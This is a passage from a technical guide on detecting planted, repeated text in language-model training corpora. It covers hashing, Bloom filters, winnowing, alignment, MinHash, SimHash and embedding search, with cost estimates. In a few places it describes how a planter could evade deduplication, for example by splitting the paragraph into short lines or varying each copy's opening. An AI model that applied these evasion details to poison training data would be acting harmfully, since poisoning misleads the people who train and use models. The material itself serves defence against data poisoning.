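3. **Hash.** It hashes each normalised piece.
4. **Count.** It sends all records with the same hash to the same machine, which adds them up.

The last step makes shards irrelevant, because the count includes all 250 copies of the planted paragraph wherever they are stored.

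Wang and colleagues count occurrences rather than documents. Their records include document identifiers, which the program needs to reassemble the documents. Someone looking for planted text can use those identifiers to count distinct documents instead.

The hashes must be long enough that different sentences rarely share one. A trillion tokens make about 50 billion sentences of 20 tokens. A 32-bit hash has only 4.3 billion possible values, so about 12 unrelated sentences would share each value. With 64 bits, only about 70 pairs of different sentences would share a hash, and none of those pairs would come near a minimum count of 16 documents unless one of the sentences was already common.

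Replacing numbers with a placeholder before hashing helps against a planter who changes the dates or statistics in each copy, but it also groups sentences that contradict each other. "Bake the cake at 350 °F for half an hour" and the same sentence with 450 °F get the same hash, so the count for the false claim would include every page that has the sentence with the right temperature. The program keeps the original wording, so a searcher can split such a group before judging it.

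According to *LSHBloom*, CCNet normalises text differently, by converting it to lower case and stripping special characters before comparing paragraphs. Both kinds of normalisation are useful in a search, because changing the capital letters or figures in a copied passage doesn't make it original.

### When the cuts fall in different places

Suppose the planted paragraph has six sentences. The first five are longer than 32 characters, and the last is "Ask for it by name.", which has 19. The 250 pages present it in four ways:

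- On 100 pages it stands alone between blank lines, with long host sentences before and after it.
- On 80 pages the planter has put an original sentence in front of it, without a line break.
- On 40 pages it stands alone under a short heading, such as "Sleep tips", which differs from page to page.
- On 30 pages it stands alone as the last text on the page.

A program that hashes whole paragraphs groups the 170 copies that stand alone. Each of the other 80 gets a hash of its own. A program that follows Wang and colleagues' rules works with sentences and gets these counts:

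| Unit | Copies with the same hash |
| --- | --- |
| Whole paragraph | 170 |
| Sentence 1 | 210 |
| Sentences 2 to 5 | 250 each |
| Sentence 6 | 30 |

The count for sentence 1 misses 40 copies because the heading above it, "Sleep tips", has only 10 characters. The program joins the heading to the planted sentence and hashes them as one unit. Wang and colleagues mention no exception for paragraph breaks, so a blank line between the two doesn't prevent this.

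Sentence 6 is affected more because it is itself short. On 220 pages the program joins it to the host text that comes next, which is different every time. It keeps its own hash only on the 30 pages that end with the passage. A short sentence in the middle of the passage would still match, because the program would join it to the same planted sentence in every copy. For the same reason, a program that wrongly ends a sentence after "Dr." still matches the copies, as long as it makes the same mistake in each.

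The four middle sentences are enough to find this passage. But if the planter writes the whole paragraph as one long sentence and opens it differently on each page ("My neighbour swears that…", "A nurse told me that…"), each copy gets a different hash. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses repeats that cross a boundary and repeats that lie inside a longer piece. Formatting can cause similar failures by accident. Some sites break lines at a fixed width, and a program that cuts at line breaks will split their sentences into fragments that match nothing elsewhere.

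### Bloom filters

Storing a record for every sentence takes a lot of space. *Dolma* instead used a *Bloom filter*, a compact record of the items a program has already read, for all three of its deduplication passes.

In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) explain how a Bloom filter works. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To record an item, the program applies several hash functions, each of which picks one bit, and sets those bits to 1. To check a later item, it looks at the bits the same functions pick. If any of them is 0, the item is new. If all are 1, the item has probably occurred before, but other items may together have set those bits.

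A Bloom filter therefore never overlooks an item it has recorded, though it sometimes reports a new item as a repeat. For a chosen false-positive rate ε, *DataComp-LM* gives the best number of hash functions as

−ln ε / ln 2.

For a rate of 1%, this is 6.6, or seven in practice. When a filter of the right size holds everything it was built for, about half of its bits are 1, so the chance that seven bits are all 1 by accident is (1/2)⁷, or 0.8%.

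The filter has to be large enough for the corpus. In one test for *FLUX*, the developers sized a filter for 30 billion word runs and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, then processed more text than it was designed for. By the end, 91% of the bits were 1. If the filter used the ten hash functions that the formula recommends, the false-positive rate had risen to about 0.91¹⁰, or 39%.

Even so, the overfull filter removed only 8 gigabytes too much out of 944, because *FLUX*, like *DataComp-LM*, records word runs and discards a paragraph only if more than 80% of them have occurred before. Accidental matches rarely add up to that. *DataComp-LM* calculates that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, a document with 100 runs, 60 of them real repeats, has a chance below 1 in 100 million of being wrongly discarded.

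Word runs also tolerate some host text in the paragraph. The tokens in *DataComp-LM*'s 13-token runs are roughly words, so the 100-word planted paragraph has 88 such runs. With x original words in front of it, the paragraph has 88 + x runs, and the repeated share is

88 / (88 + x).

This stays above 80% for up to 21 extra words. If the planter's 80 original sentences are all within that limit, the program removes every copy except the first one it reads. If they are all longer, about 80 copies remain.

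The program splits paragraphs at every line break and ignores any piece under 13 tokens. A planter who knows these rules can evade it more easily by breaking the planted paragraph into nine lines of at most 12 words, like a verse or a list. None of the 250 copies would then be compared. Wang and colleagues' program would still count those lines, since a line of 12 words is usually longer than 32 characters.

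### What a Bloom filter can't report

A Bloom filter shows only whether an item has occurred before. Its result is the same for the 2nd copy of a passage as for the 250th, and it doesn't record which documents contained the earlier copies. It also never flags the first copy, because the passage isn't in the filter yet when the program checks it.

Whether a filter recognizes a repeat can depend on what it records from the documents it removes. Gowtham and colleagues compared a version of their filter that records nothing from those documents with one that records the parts that weren't repeats. If the filter records nothing and removes the first document containing a planted passage, it still treats the passage as new in the next document.

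Sharding matters here too, because one filter has to fit in one machine's memory. *FLUX* used a single filter for two Common Crawl releases, but its developers expect that all 116 releases would need several. *DataComp-LM* projects that, with otherwise identical settings, a single filter would leave 1.3 trillion tokens in its final corpus, while 32 separate filters would leave 3.9 trillion.

For a search, the filter is most useful as a first pass. The program reads the corpus once and records the hash and document of each sentence the filter flags. This leaves out most sentences that occur only once, which made up over 40% of the text in Wang and colleagues' corpus. The program then groups the flagged hashes as before. A sentence on 250 pages leaves 249 records, and a lookup finds the missing page. A sentence flagged by accident leaves a single record, which the searcher can discard.

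### Counting sketches

A *counting sketch* keeps approximate counts in a fixed amount of memory. The best-known kind, the count-min sketch, is a table of counters with several rows. Each row has its own hash function, which assigns every sentence to one counter in that row. When the program reads a sentence, it adds 1 to the sentence's counter in each row. To estimate how often a sentence has occurred, it takes the smallest of that sentence's counters.

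Different sentences sometimes share a counter, which can make an estimate too high but never too low. With 50 billion sentences and 10 billion counters per row, the other sentences add 5 to a counter on average. A sentence that appears 250 times would usually get an estimate between 250 and 255. Most sentences that appear once would get an estimate well under 16, because an estimate is high only if the sentence shares a counter with frequent text in every row.

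The program can count how many documents contain a sentence, instead of how often it occurs, by adding each distinct sentence only once per document. If every shard uses the same hash functions, the program can add the shards' tables together, counter by counter, to get counts for the whole corpus.

A sketch doesn't identify the host documents. To find them, the program has to read the corpus a second time, look up each sentence's estimated count and record the document whenever the estimate reaches the minimum. The sketch also has all the boundary problems of the units it counts.

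### Winnowing

A program can avoid those problems by hashing every run of k consecutive tokens, ignoring sentence and paragraph boundaries. But there are almost as many runs as tokens, so storing all the hashes would take more space than the corpus. The program has to keep only some of them as fingerprints, and they have to be the same ones in every copy of a passage.

Keeping every tenth hash doesn't work, because one extra word at the top of a page shifts all the positions after it. Keeping each hash that is divisible by some number p works better because the choice depends only on the text, but it can leave long gaps. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) reports a test of this rule with p = 50 on 500,000 web pages, which left a stretch of 29,983 characters with no hash kept.

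Winnowing slides a window of w hashes along the list and keeps the smallest hash in each window. If there is a tie, it keeps the rightmost. Neighbouring windows overlap almost completely, so they usually have the same smallest hash, which the program stores only once.

This guarantees a match for any shared run of w + k − 1 tokens. Such a run contains exactly w runs of k tokens, which fill one window. That window is identical in both documents, so the program keeps the same smallest hash from each.

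The share of hashes kept is about 2 / (w + 1). Two neighbouring windows together cover w + 1 hashes. Moving from the first window to the second produces a new fingerprint only if the smallest of those hashes is at the far left, which the window has just dropped, or at the far right, which it has just added. Those are 2 of the w + 1 positions. On the 500,000 web pages, with w = 100, the formula gives 1.980% and Schleimer and colleagues measured 1.986%. They also proved that no method that chooses from the contents of each window alone can keep a share smaller than 1.5 / (w + 1).

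### Two short texts with 25 words in common

With k = 10 and w = 16, the method always finds any shared run of 25 tokens and keeps 2/17 of the hashes, or about 12%. If the program instead kept the same fraction of hashes by divisibility, a shared run of 25 tokens would have a 13.5% chance of containing no fingerprint.

Take two texts and, for simplicity, count each word as a token:

- Text A: Our hotel serves breakfast until ten. *Velda tea has helped people sleep for hundreds of years and doctors in three countries now recommend it to anyone who wakes up at night.* Parking is free.
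- Text B: The museum reopens in May. *Velda tea has helped people sleep for hundreds of years and doctors in three countries now recommend it to anyone who wakes up at night.* Tickets cost nine pounds for adults.

The passage in italics has 25 words. Text A has 34 words and therefore 25 runs of ten, and text B has 36 words and 27 runs. The table gives each run an invented hash, in order, with the fingerprints in bold:

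| | Runs that start before the passage | Runs inside the passage | Runs that end after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text A | 67, 29, 88, **5**, 74, 51 | 71, 38, 90, 55, 26, 83, 64, **12**, 47, 95, 33, 78, 59, 21, 86, 42 | 60, 97, 35 |
| Text B | 44, 80, 18, 93, 62 | 71, 38, 90, 55, 26, 83, 64, **12**, 47, 95, 33, 78, 59, 21, 86, 42 | 70, **8**, 53, 99, 31, 76 |

Text A has ten windows. The smallest hash is 5 in the first four and 12 in the other six, which start after the 5. Text B has twelve windows. The smallest hash is 12 in the first seven and 8 in the last five.

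The program therefore stores 5 and 12 for text A, and 12 and 8 for text B. The shared fingerprint, 12, is the hash of "hundreds of years and doctors in three countries now recommend". The host text can add other fingerprints but can't remove this one, because one window in each text contains only the 16 inner runs.

Barring a hash collision, a shared fingerprint proves only that two documents have ten tokens in common. Lee and colleagues found that matches much shorter than that are often coincidental, so ten is about as low as k should go. Raising k to 20 while keeping the guarantee at 25 tokens would require w = 6, and the program would then keep 2/7 of the hashes, or about 29%.

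Pages that repeat the same few characters need a small change to the rule. In a long row of zeros, every run has the same hash, so always keeping the rightmost one produces a new fingerprint at nearly every step. Schleimer and colleagues revised the rule to keep the previous window's choice if no hash in the current window is smaller, which leaves one fingerprint per window length on such text.

### From fingerprints to the whole passage

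The planted paragraph has 130 tokens, so 106 windows lie entirely inside it. These windows give about 13 fingerprints, which are the same on all 250 pages regardless of the surrounding text. The program stores each fingerprint with its document and position, then groups equal fingerprints across the corpus, just as it would group sentence hashes.

This stage discards most fingerprints. In a sample of 20,000 web pages, Schleimer and colleagues found that 82% of fingerprints occurred once and 14% twice. A larger corpus would contain more repeats, but requiring each fingerprint to appear in at least 16 documents would still discard many.

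About 13 lists of the same 250 pages remain for the planted paragraph. The program groups them by looking for fingerprints that share most of their documents and stay the same distance apart. If one fingerprint is at token 212 on one page and token 845 on another, and a second is at tokens 221 and 854, they are nine tokens apart on both pages and probably come from one passage. The distance matters because a website's menu and footer also appear on the same pages, but the distance between them varies with the length of the article. The lists don't have to be identical, since one sentence of the passage might be a quotation that also appears elsewhere.

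Schleimer and colleagues do something similar in MOSS, a service that detects plagiarism in programming assignments. When two fingerprints are consecutive in both of two documents, MOSS joins them into a longer match. It compares documents in pairs only after using the index to find which ones share fingerprints. A corpus search can avoid comparing pairs by working with the lists.

Joined fingerprints usually miss the ends of a passage. With these settings, the first can start up to 15 tokens into the paragraph, and the last can stop up to 15 tokens before the paragraph ends. Schleimer and colleagues suggest running an exact substring search on only the documents that match. Here that means building a suffix array for 250 pages, or about 325,000 tokens, which an ordinary laptop can do.

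## Finding edited and reworded copies

An exact search can miss copies of a passage that have small edits throughout, because they may share no identical stretch long enough to detect, even though a reader would recognise them at once. Such copies still matter because they add to a model's memorisation of the passage. Shilov and colleagues found that a copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced adds about two thirds as much as an exact one.

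### What the edits leave intact

Suppose two 100-token copies differ at 8 positions. Those positions divide the 92 unchanged tokens into at most nine runs. The runs average at least 10.2 tokens, so at least one must have 11 or more. For copies of L tokens that differ at d positions, the longest unchanged run has at least

(L − d) / (d + 1)

tokens, rounded up.

The longest run of tokens shared by the two copies is as short as 11 only if the differences are almost evenly spaced. If the differences fall at random, the longest run averages about 30 tokens. A search with a 50-token minimum would then match the copies about 3% of the time, and one with a 30-token minimum about 44% of the time. A search with an 11-token minimum would always match them.

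Many copies also make the passage easier to find. Suppose 250 pages contain the same 100-token passage, each with ten random tokens replaced. On average, a given 30-token stretch stays intact in about 6 copies, below the suggested minimum of 16 documents. A given 10-token stretch stays intact in about 83, and virtually every copy keeps at least one stretch of that length.

A match that short may be a coincidence, so a program treats it only as an anchor.

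### Anchor, extend and filter

The usual method has three steps:

1. **Anchor.** Find short exact matches between two documents, for example with the winnowed fingerprints described above.
2. **Extend.** Join the anchors that line up. For each anchor, subtract its position in one document from its position in the other. Anchors from the same copied passage give nearly the same difference, which shifts slightly wherever someone has added or removed words. Coincidental matches give scattered differences.
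3. **Filter.** Score the joined region and discard it if the score is too low.

For the score, a program can use *local alignment*, which finds the best-matching stretch of two texts and ignores the rest. The standard algorithm is Smith–Waterman. Suppose it gives 2 points for a matching word and takes off 1 for a different word or a skipped one. It fills in a table in which the entry for word i of one text and word j of the other is the largest of four numbers:

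- 0
- the entry for (i − 1, j − 1), plus 2 if the two words match or minus 1 if they don't
- the entry for (i − 1, j), minus 1
- the entry for (i, j − 1), minus 1

The 0 lets a match begin anywhere, regardless of the text before it. The highest entry in the table marks the end of the best match, and the program traces back from there to its beginning. Here is an alignment of two versions of a sentence:

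| First text | Velda | tea | has | helped | (skip) | people | sleep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second text | Velda | tea | often | helped | tired | people | sleep |
| Points | +2 | +2 | −1 | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Running total | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

No more than two consecutive words match, but the whole sentence scores 8. If the host texts continue with different words, the score starts to fall, so the match ends at "sleep".

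Aligning two 1,000-word pages takes a table of a million entries, far too many to fill in for every pair of pages in a corpus. Anchors show which pairs to compare and where, so the table can cover just the region around the planted paragraph. A region of 120 by 120 words needs only 14,400 entries.

### How well chains of anchors work

*FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that checks whether any part of a given text occurs in a corpus. The tool takes fingerprints of four-word runs with a winnowing window of six, which guarantees an anchor (a matching fingerprint) in any shared run of nine words. It joins two anchors into a chain if they are at most 30 characters apart in the given text and their spacing in the corpus differs from that by at most 10 characters. It discards chains with fewer than five anchors and uses the length of the longest remaining chain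 as the score.

To test the tool, they took fragments of documents from a corpus, changed details such as hyphens, capitals and quotation marks, and attached unrelated text. Each fragment still shared roughly half a page with its source, as measured by local alignment. They also made texts that should not match, by shuffling and paraphrasing corpus documents until no shared stretch longer than a sentence or two remained. The table gives the AUC for telling the two kinds apart:

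| Method | Wikipedia | Research papers | Web pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword ranking | 0.066 | 0.569 | 0.581 |
| Embeddings of whole documents | 0.000 | not tested | not tested |
| Number of shared fingerprints | 0.868 | 0.335 | 0.907 |
| Longest chain of fingerprints | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

Counting shared fingerprints fails on research papers because a long paper can share many scattered phrases with a shuffled version of itself. Requiring the fingerprints to line up in chains solves this, and it also worked on shorter fragments. When Olsen and colleagues halved the alignment score that a fragment had to reach, the AUC for chains stayed at 0.98 or above on all three corpora, while the AUC for shared fingerprints on research papers fell to 0.12.

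These results cover formatting changes, not replaced words. Replacing one word destroys four of the four-word runs, so the nearest intact runs on either side begin five words apart, or about 30 characters. Winnowing keeps only about two runs in seven, so the gap between anchors would usually exceed the 30-character limit and break the chain. If the differences were evenly spaced about ten words apart, each unchanged stretch would contain only about two anchors, and the tool would discard them all. Finding edited copies would require allowing longer gaps, or shorter chains followed by an alignment.

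Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity*, criticize methods of this kind more generally for having many settings that are hard to tune and giving no guarantee of accuracy. Strict filtering can also miss real matches. *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2022) describes a search for copied and paraphrased text in the output of language models that adds further checks after alignment. The search had high precision but low recall, meaning that most of the reported matches were real but it missed many others.

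When the passage is unknown, using every page as a query is slow. Olsen and colleagues report that one query against 50.7 million web pages took about 0.45 seconds on a 64-core machine, so querying with every page would take about nine months at that rate. It is better to group equal fingerprints across the corpus first, then align pages only within each group. With edited copies, different fingerprints survive on different pages, so the program has to combine groups that share many pages, since a single group may not contain all 250.

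### Comparing passages instead of pages

Another approach is to keep Jaccard similarity but apply it to passages. A 100-token passage has 96 five-token shingles. If two copies differ at 8 well-spaced positions, each difference spoils five shingles, which leaves 56 in common. The similarity of the copies is

56 / (96 + 96 − 56) = 56 / 136 ≈ 0.41,

compared with about 0.05 for two whole host pages that share an unedited paragraph. A similarity of 0.41 still falls well short of the 0.8 that developers often require for documents. With single tokens instead of shingles, the copies share 92 of 108 distinct tokens if no token repeats, and the similarity rises to 0.85.

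An unknown passage could begin and end anywhere. A page of 1,300 tokens contains 783,126 sequences of at least 50 tokens, so hashing each one separately would be impractical.

### Compact windows

*Near-Duplicate Sequence Search at Scale for Large Language Model Memorization Evaluation* (Peng, Wang and Deng, 2023) groups sequences that have the same smallest hash. A program gives every token on a page a hash and finds the smallest. Every sequence that includes this token has the same smallest hash, so one record can represent them all. The program then cuts the page at that token and repeats the process on each side, stopping when a piece is shorter than the minimum length t. Each record, called a *compact window*, stores the start and end of a piece and the position of its smallest hash.

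In one example, a text has 17 tokens, the minimum length is 5, and the smallest hash is at position 13. The program produces five windows:

| Piece of text | Position of smallest hash | Sequences represented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens 1 to 17 | 13 | 65 |
| Tokens 1 to 12 | 6 | 42 |
| Tokens 1 to 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Tokens 7 to 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Tokens 8 to 12 | 8 | 5 |

The first row has 65 sequences because a sequence that includes token 13 can start at any of 13 positions and end at any of 5. Together the windows cover each of the 91 sequences of at least five tokens exactly once, as well as some shorter ones.

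Peng and colleagues also calculated how many windows to expect. If every token in a text of n distinct tokens is equally likely to have the smallest hash, the expected number S(n) is one for the whole text plus the expected numbers for the two pieces on either side of the cut:

S(n) = 1 + (2/n) × [S(0) + S(1) + … + S(n − 1)].

Pieces shorter than t contribute nothing. The solution is

S(n) = 2(n + 1)/(t + 1) − 1,

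which gives exactly five for the example. The number is roughly 2n/t, because the program stops cutting once the pieces are shorter than t. A page of 1,300 tokens needs only about 50 windows for a minimum length of 50, instead of 783,126 separate hashes.

One smallest hash is weak evidence of similarity, so the program repeats the process with several hash functions, such as 32. To search for a passage, it calculates the passage's smallest hash under each function and retrieves the windows with the same values. It reports any sequence that lies in these windows for enough of the functions, which is at least 23 of the 32 for a similarity threshold of 0.7. The edited pair, with a single-token similarity of 0.85, would match under about 27 functions and almost always pass.

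Peng and colleagues tried the search on OpenWebText, a corpus of 8 million web texts whose makers had already removed duplicate and near-duplicate documents. They searched for 100 passages written by the language model GPT-2. None had an exact match in the corpus, but they averaged 13 near-duplicates each at a threshold of 0.7. Exact passage matching and whole-document comparison can therefore both miss many similar passages, although the test doesn't show how many of these near-duplicates were real copies.

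The guarantee covers only sequences whose *estimated* similarity reaches the threshold, and the estimate varies with the choice of hash functions. Jaccard similarity on single tokens also ignores word order and gives every word equal weight. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues give the example of "I read about Einstein in a book", which has a similarity of 4/9 with both "I studied Einstein through a book" and "I roamed about in a castle" because it shares four words with each, though only the first is close in meaning.

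Their 2025 version gives rare words more weight, which brings the similarity to about 0.5 for the sentence about Einstein and nearly 0 for the one about the castle. The tokens can also be short runs of words instead of single words, which preserves some of the order. Peng, Zhang and Deng (2024), in *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment with One Permutation Hashing*, focus on reducing the computing resources the index needs and speeding up the search. All these methods start with a query, so they are better suited to finding more copies of a suspected passage than to discovering the passage in the first place.

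### SimHash on 1.4 billion paragraphs

Comparing every paragraph in a large collection with every other is possible if the edits are very small. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, did this for 983,003 digitised books from Harvard Library. Copies of the same text often differed by a few characters because of scanning errors.

They divided the books into 1.39 billion paragraphs and used SimHash to turn each one into a string of 128 bits. They treated two paragraphs as duplicates if their strings differed in at most five bits. To find such pairs, they cut each string into six bands. Five differences can affect at most five bands, so at least one band must be identical. They sorted the paragraphs by each band in turn and compared only those with the same value in that band.

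The search found 51 million groups of duplicates, containing about 124 million paragraphs. Most groups were small:

| Copies in group | Number of groups |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 40,123,977 |
| 3 to 10 | 10,922,122 |
| 11 to 100 | 186,069 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 1,376 |
| More than 1,000 | 85 |

The two largest groups were versions of a notice about library fines, with 21,056 and 19,072 copies. The next largest were table fragments, such as rows of "Do." for "ditto". A passage with 250 copies would be among the 1,376 on the list, which one person could read in a few days. A web corpus has far more boilerplate, so its list would be much longer.

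However, a limit of five bits allows very little editing. If two texts have a share c of their character runs in common, the expected number of different bits is about

128 × arccos(c) / π.

The 100-token passage has about 400 characters, and the pipeline appears to use runs of nine characters. Replacing 8 tokens would change about a quarter of these runs, so c would be about 0.75 and the strings would differ in about 29 bits. Even one changed character would alter about nine bits on average. Raising the limit to 30 bits would require 31 bands of about four bits each. Four bits have only 16 possible values, so each band would group huge numbers of unrelated paragraphs.

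How the books were divided also matters. Lowry-Duda and colleagues ignored printed paragraph breaks and cut the text where its subject seemed to change, based on embeddings of the surrounding sentences. This might isolate a planted passage about tea on a page about bridges. But if the passage fits the subject of the page, the program may cut it differently on each page where it appears.

### Passages that a machine has paraphrased

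Full paraphrasing may leave almost no matching runs of words. The clearest measurements of how this affects detection come from PAN, a series of public competitions in text analysis. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a test using pairs of research papers. In each pair, a language model had paraphrased paragraphs from one paper and put them into the other. Entrants had to find the reused passages and match them to their sources.

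The organisers compared the entries with a program from 2012 that looks for shared word runs, and with programs that match paragraphs by their embeddings. They also ran them on an older plagiarism dataset. Recall here is the share of reused text that a program found, and precision is the share of text it flagged that was really reused:

| Method | Recall, paraphrased | Precision, paraphrased | Recall, older data | Precision, older data |
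| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared word runs | 8% | 59% | 35% | 99% |
| Embeddings from Linq | 82% | 58% | 45% | 71% |
| Embeddings from Qwen2 | 57% | 32% | 49% | 4% |

Searching for shared words missed 92% of the paraphrased text, while the best embeddings missed 18%. The embeddings did worse on the older data partly because the programs compared whole paragraphs, and some of the older copied passages were shorter than a paragraph.

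One team first discarded sentence pairs that shared too few words, then checked the rest with a trained classifier. This method reached 53% precision but only 12% recall. The organisers suspect the early filter was too aggressive. A filter based on shared words removes the reworded copies that a paraphrase search is meant to find.

These figures are too optimistic for a corpus search. The programs had to compare only two papers at a time, and in most pairs one contained text copied from the other. Between 20% and 100% of the paragraphs in those papers were reused, far more than in a host document. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the 2025 task didn't realistically represent how people might use language models to plagiarise, and that the exact boundaries of a passage mean less once someone has substantially paraphrased it.

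The 2026 competition was closer to a corpus search. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, had language models combine two to four papers into a new one, and entrants had to find the sources among 100,000 articles. The results below are for 200 generated papers:

| Method | Sources in top 10 | Sources in top 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings only (E5) | 43% | 68% |
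| The same embeddings and keywords | 61% | 82% |
| Keywords only, one paragraph at a time | 63% | not reported |
| Embeddings and keywords, one sentence at a time | 85% | 96% |

Keywords remained useful even though language models had rewritten the text. The most successful team searched with each sentence separately and combined the results. In its tests, single sentences worked better than groups of up to ten sentences or the whole paper, probably because a longer query mixes material from several sources. A long query can likewise mix a planted passage with the host text around it.

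The organisers also noticed that language models rarely change numbers when they paraphrase. A reworded planted passage will probably keep its numbers and the name of whatever it promotes, so a searcher can look for unusual combinations of the two. But the organisers chose papers that still had recoverable traces of their sources, so success rates on more thoroughly rewritten text may be lower.

### Embeddings of overlapping windows

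To keep the host text from diluting a short passage, a program can cut each page into overlapping windows and embed each one separately. If the windows are 100 words long and start every 50 words, a 1,000-word page has 19 of them. At least one will contain 75 or more words of the planted paragraph, wherever the paragraph starts. In the toy model used earlier, two windows that are three quarters planted text have a cosine similarity of 0.9, compared with 0.012 for the whole pages.

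The program then uses a *nearest-neighbour search* to find the embeddings closest to each window's embedding. An index makes this much faster than comparing every pair, although most indexes are approximate and miss some neighbours. If many windows from unrelated pages are close to one another, they may contain paraphrases of the same passage.

Two passages can have very similar embeddings just because they are about the same subject, as when two people independently recommend chamomile tea for sleep. A page that disputes the planted claim may also be close to it, because it uses the same names and discusses the same question. In the 2025 PAN task, the organisers deliberately paired papers on similar subjects, and about two thirds of the text flagged using Qwen2's embeddings was not reused.

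The *FindMyText* experiment shows the same problem in an extreme form. Its AUC of 0.000 means the embeddings ranked practically every shuffled and paraphrased article above every text containing a real copied fragment. This was partly by design, since the test used whole-document embeddings and counted paraphrases as wrong answers, although someone looking for reworded planted text would want to find some of them. Still, the result shows that closeness in meaning can't distinguish a copied passage from another text on the same subject.

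False matches become a bigger problem as the corpus grows. A trillion tokens make about 770 million pages of this length, or nearly 15 billion windows. Even if only one unrelated window in 100 million passed the similarity threshold, a planted window would have about 150 false neighbours alongside its 249 real ones. Windows on popular subjects would have many more false neighbours, and most of their matches would be ordinary writing.

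Embeddings are therefore best for finding candidate groups of free paraphrases. A searcher can rank these groups by whether their pages share rare names, numbers or short phrases, without requiring a long match. The searcher can then read a sample from each group to check whether the pages make the same specific claims in the same order, which is stronger evidence of a common source than a shared subject.

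## Choosing the unit and the threshold, and what each choice costs

Comparing passages by meaning can find copies that a search for identical sentences misses, but it takes more computing resources and returns more text that nobody planted. The table compares seven methods on a corpus of one trillion tokens. It assumes 770 million pages of 1,300 tokens each, with 100 tokens to a paragraph and 20 to a sentence. Each stored hash takes 8 bytes, and the record of its source takes another 8.

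| Method | Shortest passage found | What it misses | Typical false alarm | Storage | Computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document MinHash | One that fills 82% of each page, at a threshold of 0.7 | Passages on otherwise different pages | Product pages from one template | 0.1 to 5 TB | About 4 server-hours |
| Paragraph hash | Any complete paragraph | Paragraphs with a word added or changed | Cookie notices, bylines | 0.16 TB | One pass over the text |
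| Sentence hash | One sentence of at least 32 characters | Copies with an edit in every sentence | Stock phrases | 0.8 TB | One pass over the text |
| Winnowing | 25 tokens, with runs of 10 and windows of 16 | Copies with no shared run of 10 tokens, and some with runs of 10 to 24 | Quotations, common phrases | 1.9 TB | One pass and a large sort |
| Suffix array | Any chosen minimum, such as 30 tokens | Copies with no shared run of that length | Licences, quotations | 8 TB | About 5,800 processor-hours |
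| Alignment | About ten words, given an anchor | Copies without an anchor | Templates with different names filled in | Little beyond the anchors | 14,400 table entries per pair of 120-word regions |
| Passage embeddings | About 75 tokens, with windows of 100 | Shorter passages, which the host text dilutes | Other writing on the same subject | 15 TB | About 560 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), plus the neighbour search |

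The storage figures leave out the text itself, which takes about 4 TB as characters. Several of the other figures are rough because they come from scaling measurements made on smaller or larger corpora.

### Costs measured on real corpora

Lee and colleagues built their suffix array for the 350 GB C4 dataset on a rented machine with 96 cores and 768 GB of memory. The build took under 12 hours, or about 1,000 hours of processor time, and the finished array filled 1.5 TB. Finding and removing the repeats took less than another hour. The text had to fit in memory, but the array could stay on disk.

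*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) gives C4's size as 172 billion tokens. A trillion tokens is 5.8 times as much, so the same program would need about 5,800 processor-hours and 2 TB of memory. The array would take 8 TB at 8 bytes per token. A machine with 96 cores and enough memory would finish in about three days. Newer programs can be much faster, as Khan's time of 37 minutes for the Pile shows.

These figures assume one entry per token. A suffix array with an entry for every byte is about six times the size of the text, or 24 TB here. The compressed index in *Infini-gram mini* is 0.44 times the size of the text, or 1.8 TB. Its developers indexed 46 TB of text in 50 days on one server with 128 virtual processors, and calculate that 75 such servers would have needed 19 hours. At the same rate, one server would index the trillion-token corpus in a little over four days.

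Published figures for the time and disk space MinHash needs vary widely. *LSHBloom* reports a test on 39 million academic documents in which ordinary MinHash took over 37 hours on a 32-core server and used more than 200 GB of disk. The version that stores its bands in Bloom filters took three hours and used 11 GB. The paper projects that the ordinary index would need 277 TB for 5 billion documents and 555 TB for 100 billion, which is probably an error, because twenty times as many documents would take only twice the space. Its own measurement implies about 26 TB for 5 billion.

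*PUFFER* processed 2.5 billion documents, or about 10 trillion tokens, in around five hours on eight servers, including the time to read the files and write the cleaned corpus. That is about four server-hours per trillion tokens. Per server, it processed about 60 times as many documents an hour as ordinary MinHash did in the other test. The servers and documents differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the programs, so it makes sense to time the actual program on a sample before budgeting for a search.

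*PUFFER* gives a headline time of 1.75 hours for a billion documents, but this excludes computing the signatures. In the same tests, preparing signatures for some of the rival programs took about 10,500 seconds per 25 million documents, or about 117 hours for a billion.

*PUFFER* uses 128 bytes of storage per document, compared with about 6.5 kilobytes for an ordinary table in memory. For 770 million pages, the totals are 0.1 TB and 5 TB.

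Even the slower programs use little energy compared with training. Lee and colleagues used about 41.5 kilowatt-hours to run MinHash on C4, with settings they describe as more thorough than necessary. They estimate that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for two passes over C4 used 5,860 kilowatt-hours, about 140 times as much. The computing required is therefore a weak reason for a developer to skip a search for repeated wording.

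### Embeddings compared with training

Embedding the whole corpus is the most expensive option in the table. With windows of 100 tokens that start every 50 tokens, a trillion tokens give

1,000,000,000,000 / 50 = 20 billion windows.

If the embedding model produces 384 numbers per window and each takes 2 bytes, the embeddings fill about 15 TB.

Running a model takes roughly 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes roughly 6. The windows overlap, so the embedding model reads every token twice. For an embedding model with 100 million parameters, the total is

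2 × 100 million × 2 trillion = 4 × 10²⁰ operations.

Training a model with 7 billion parameters once on the same text takes

6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion = 4.2 × 10²² operations.

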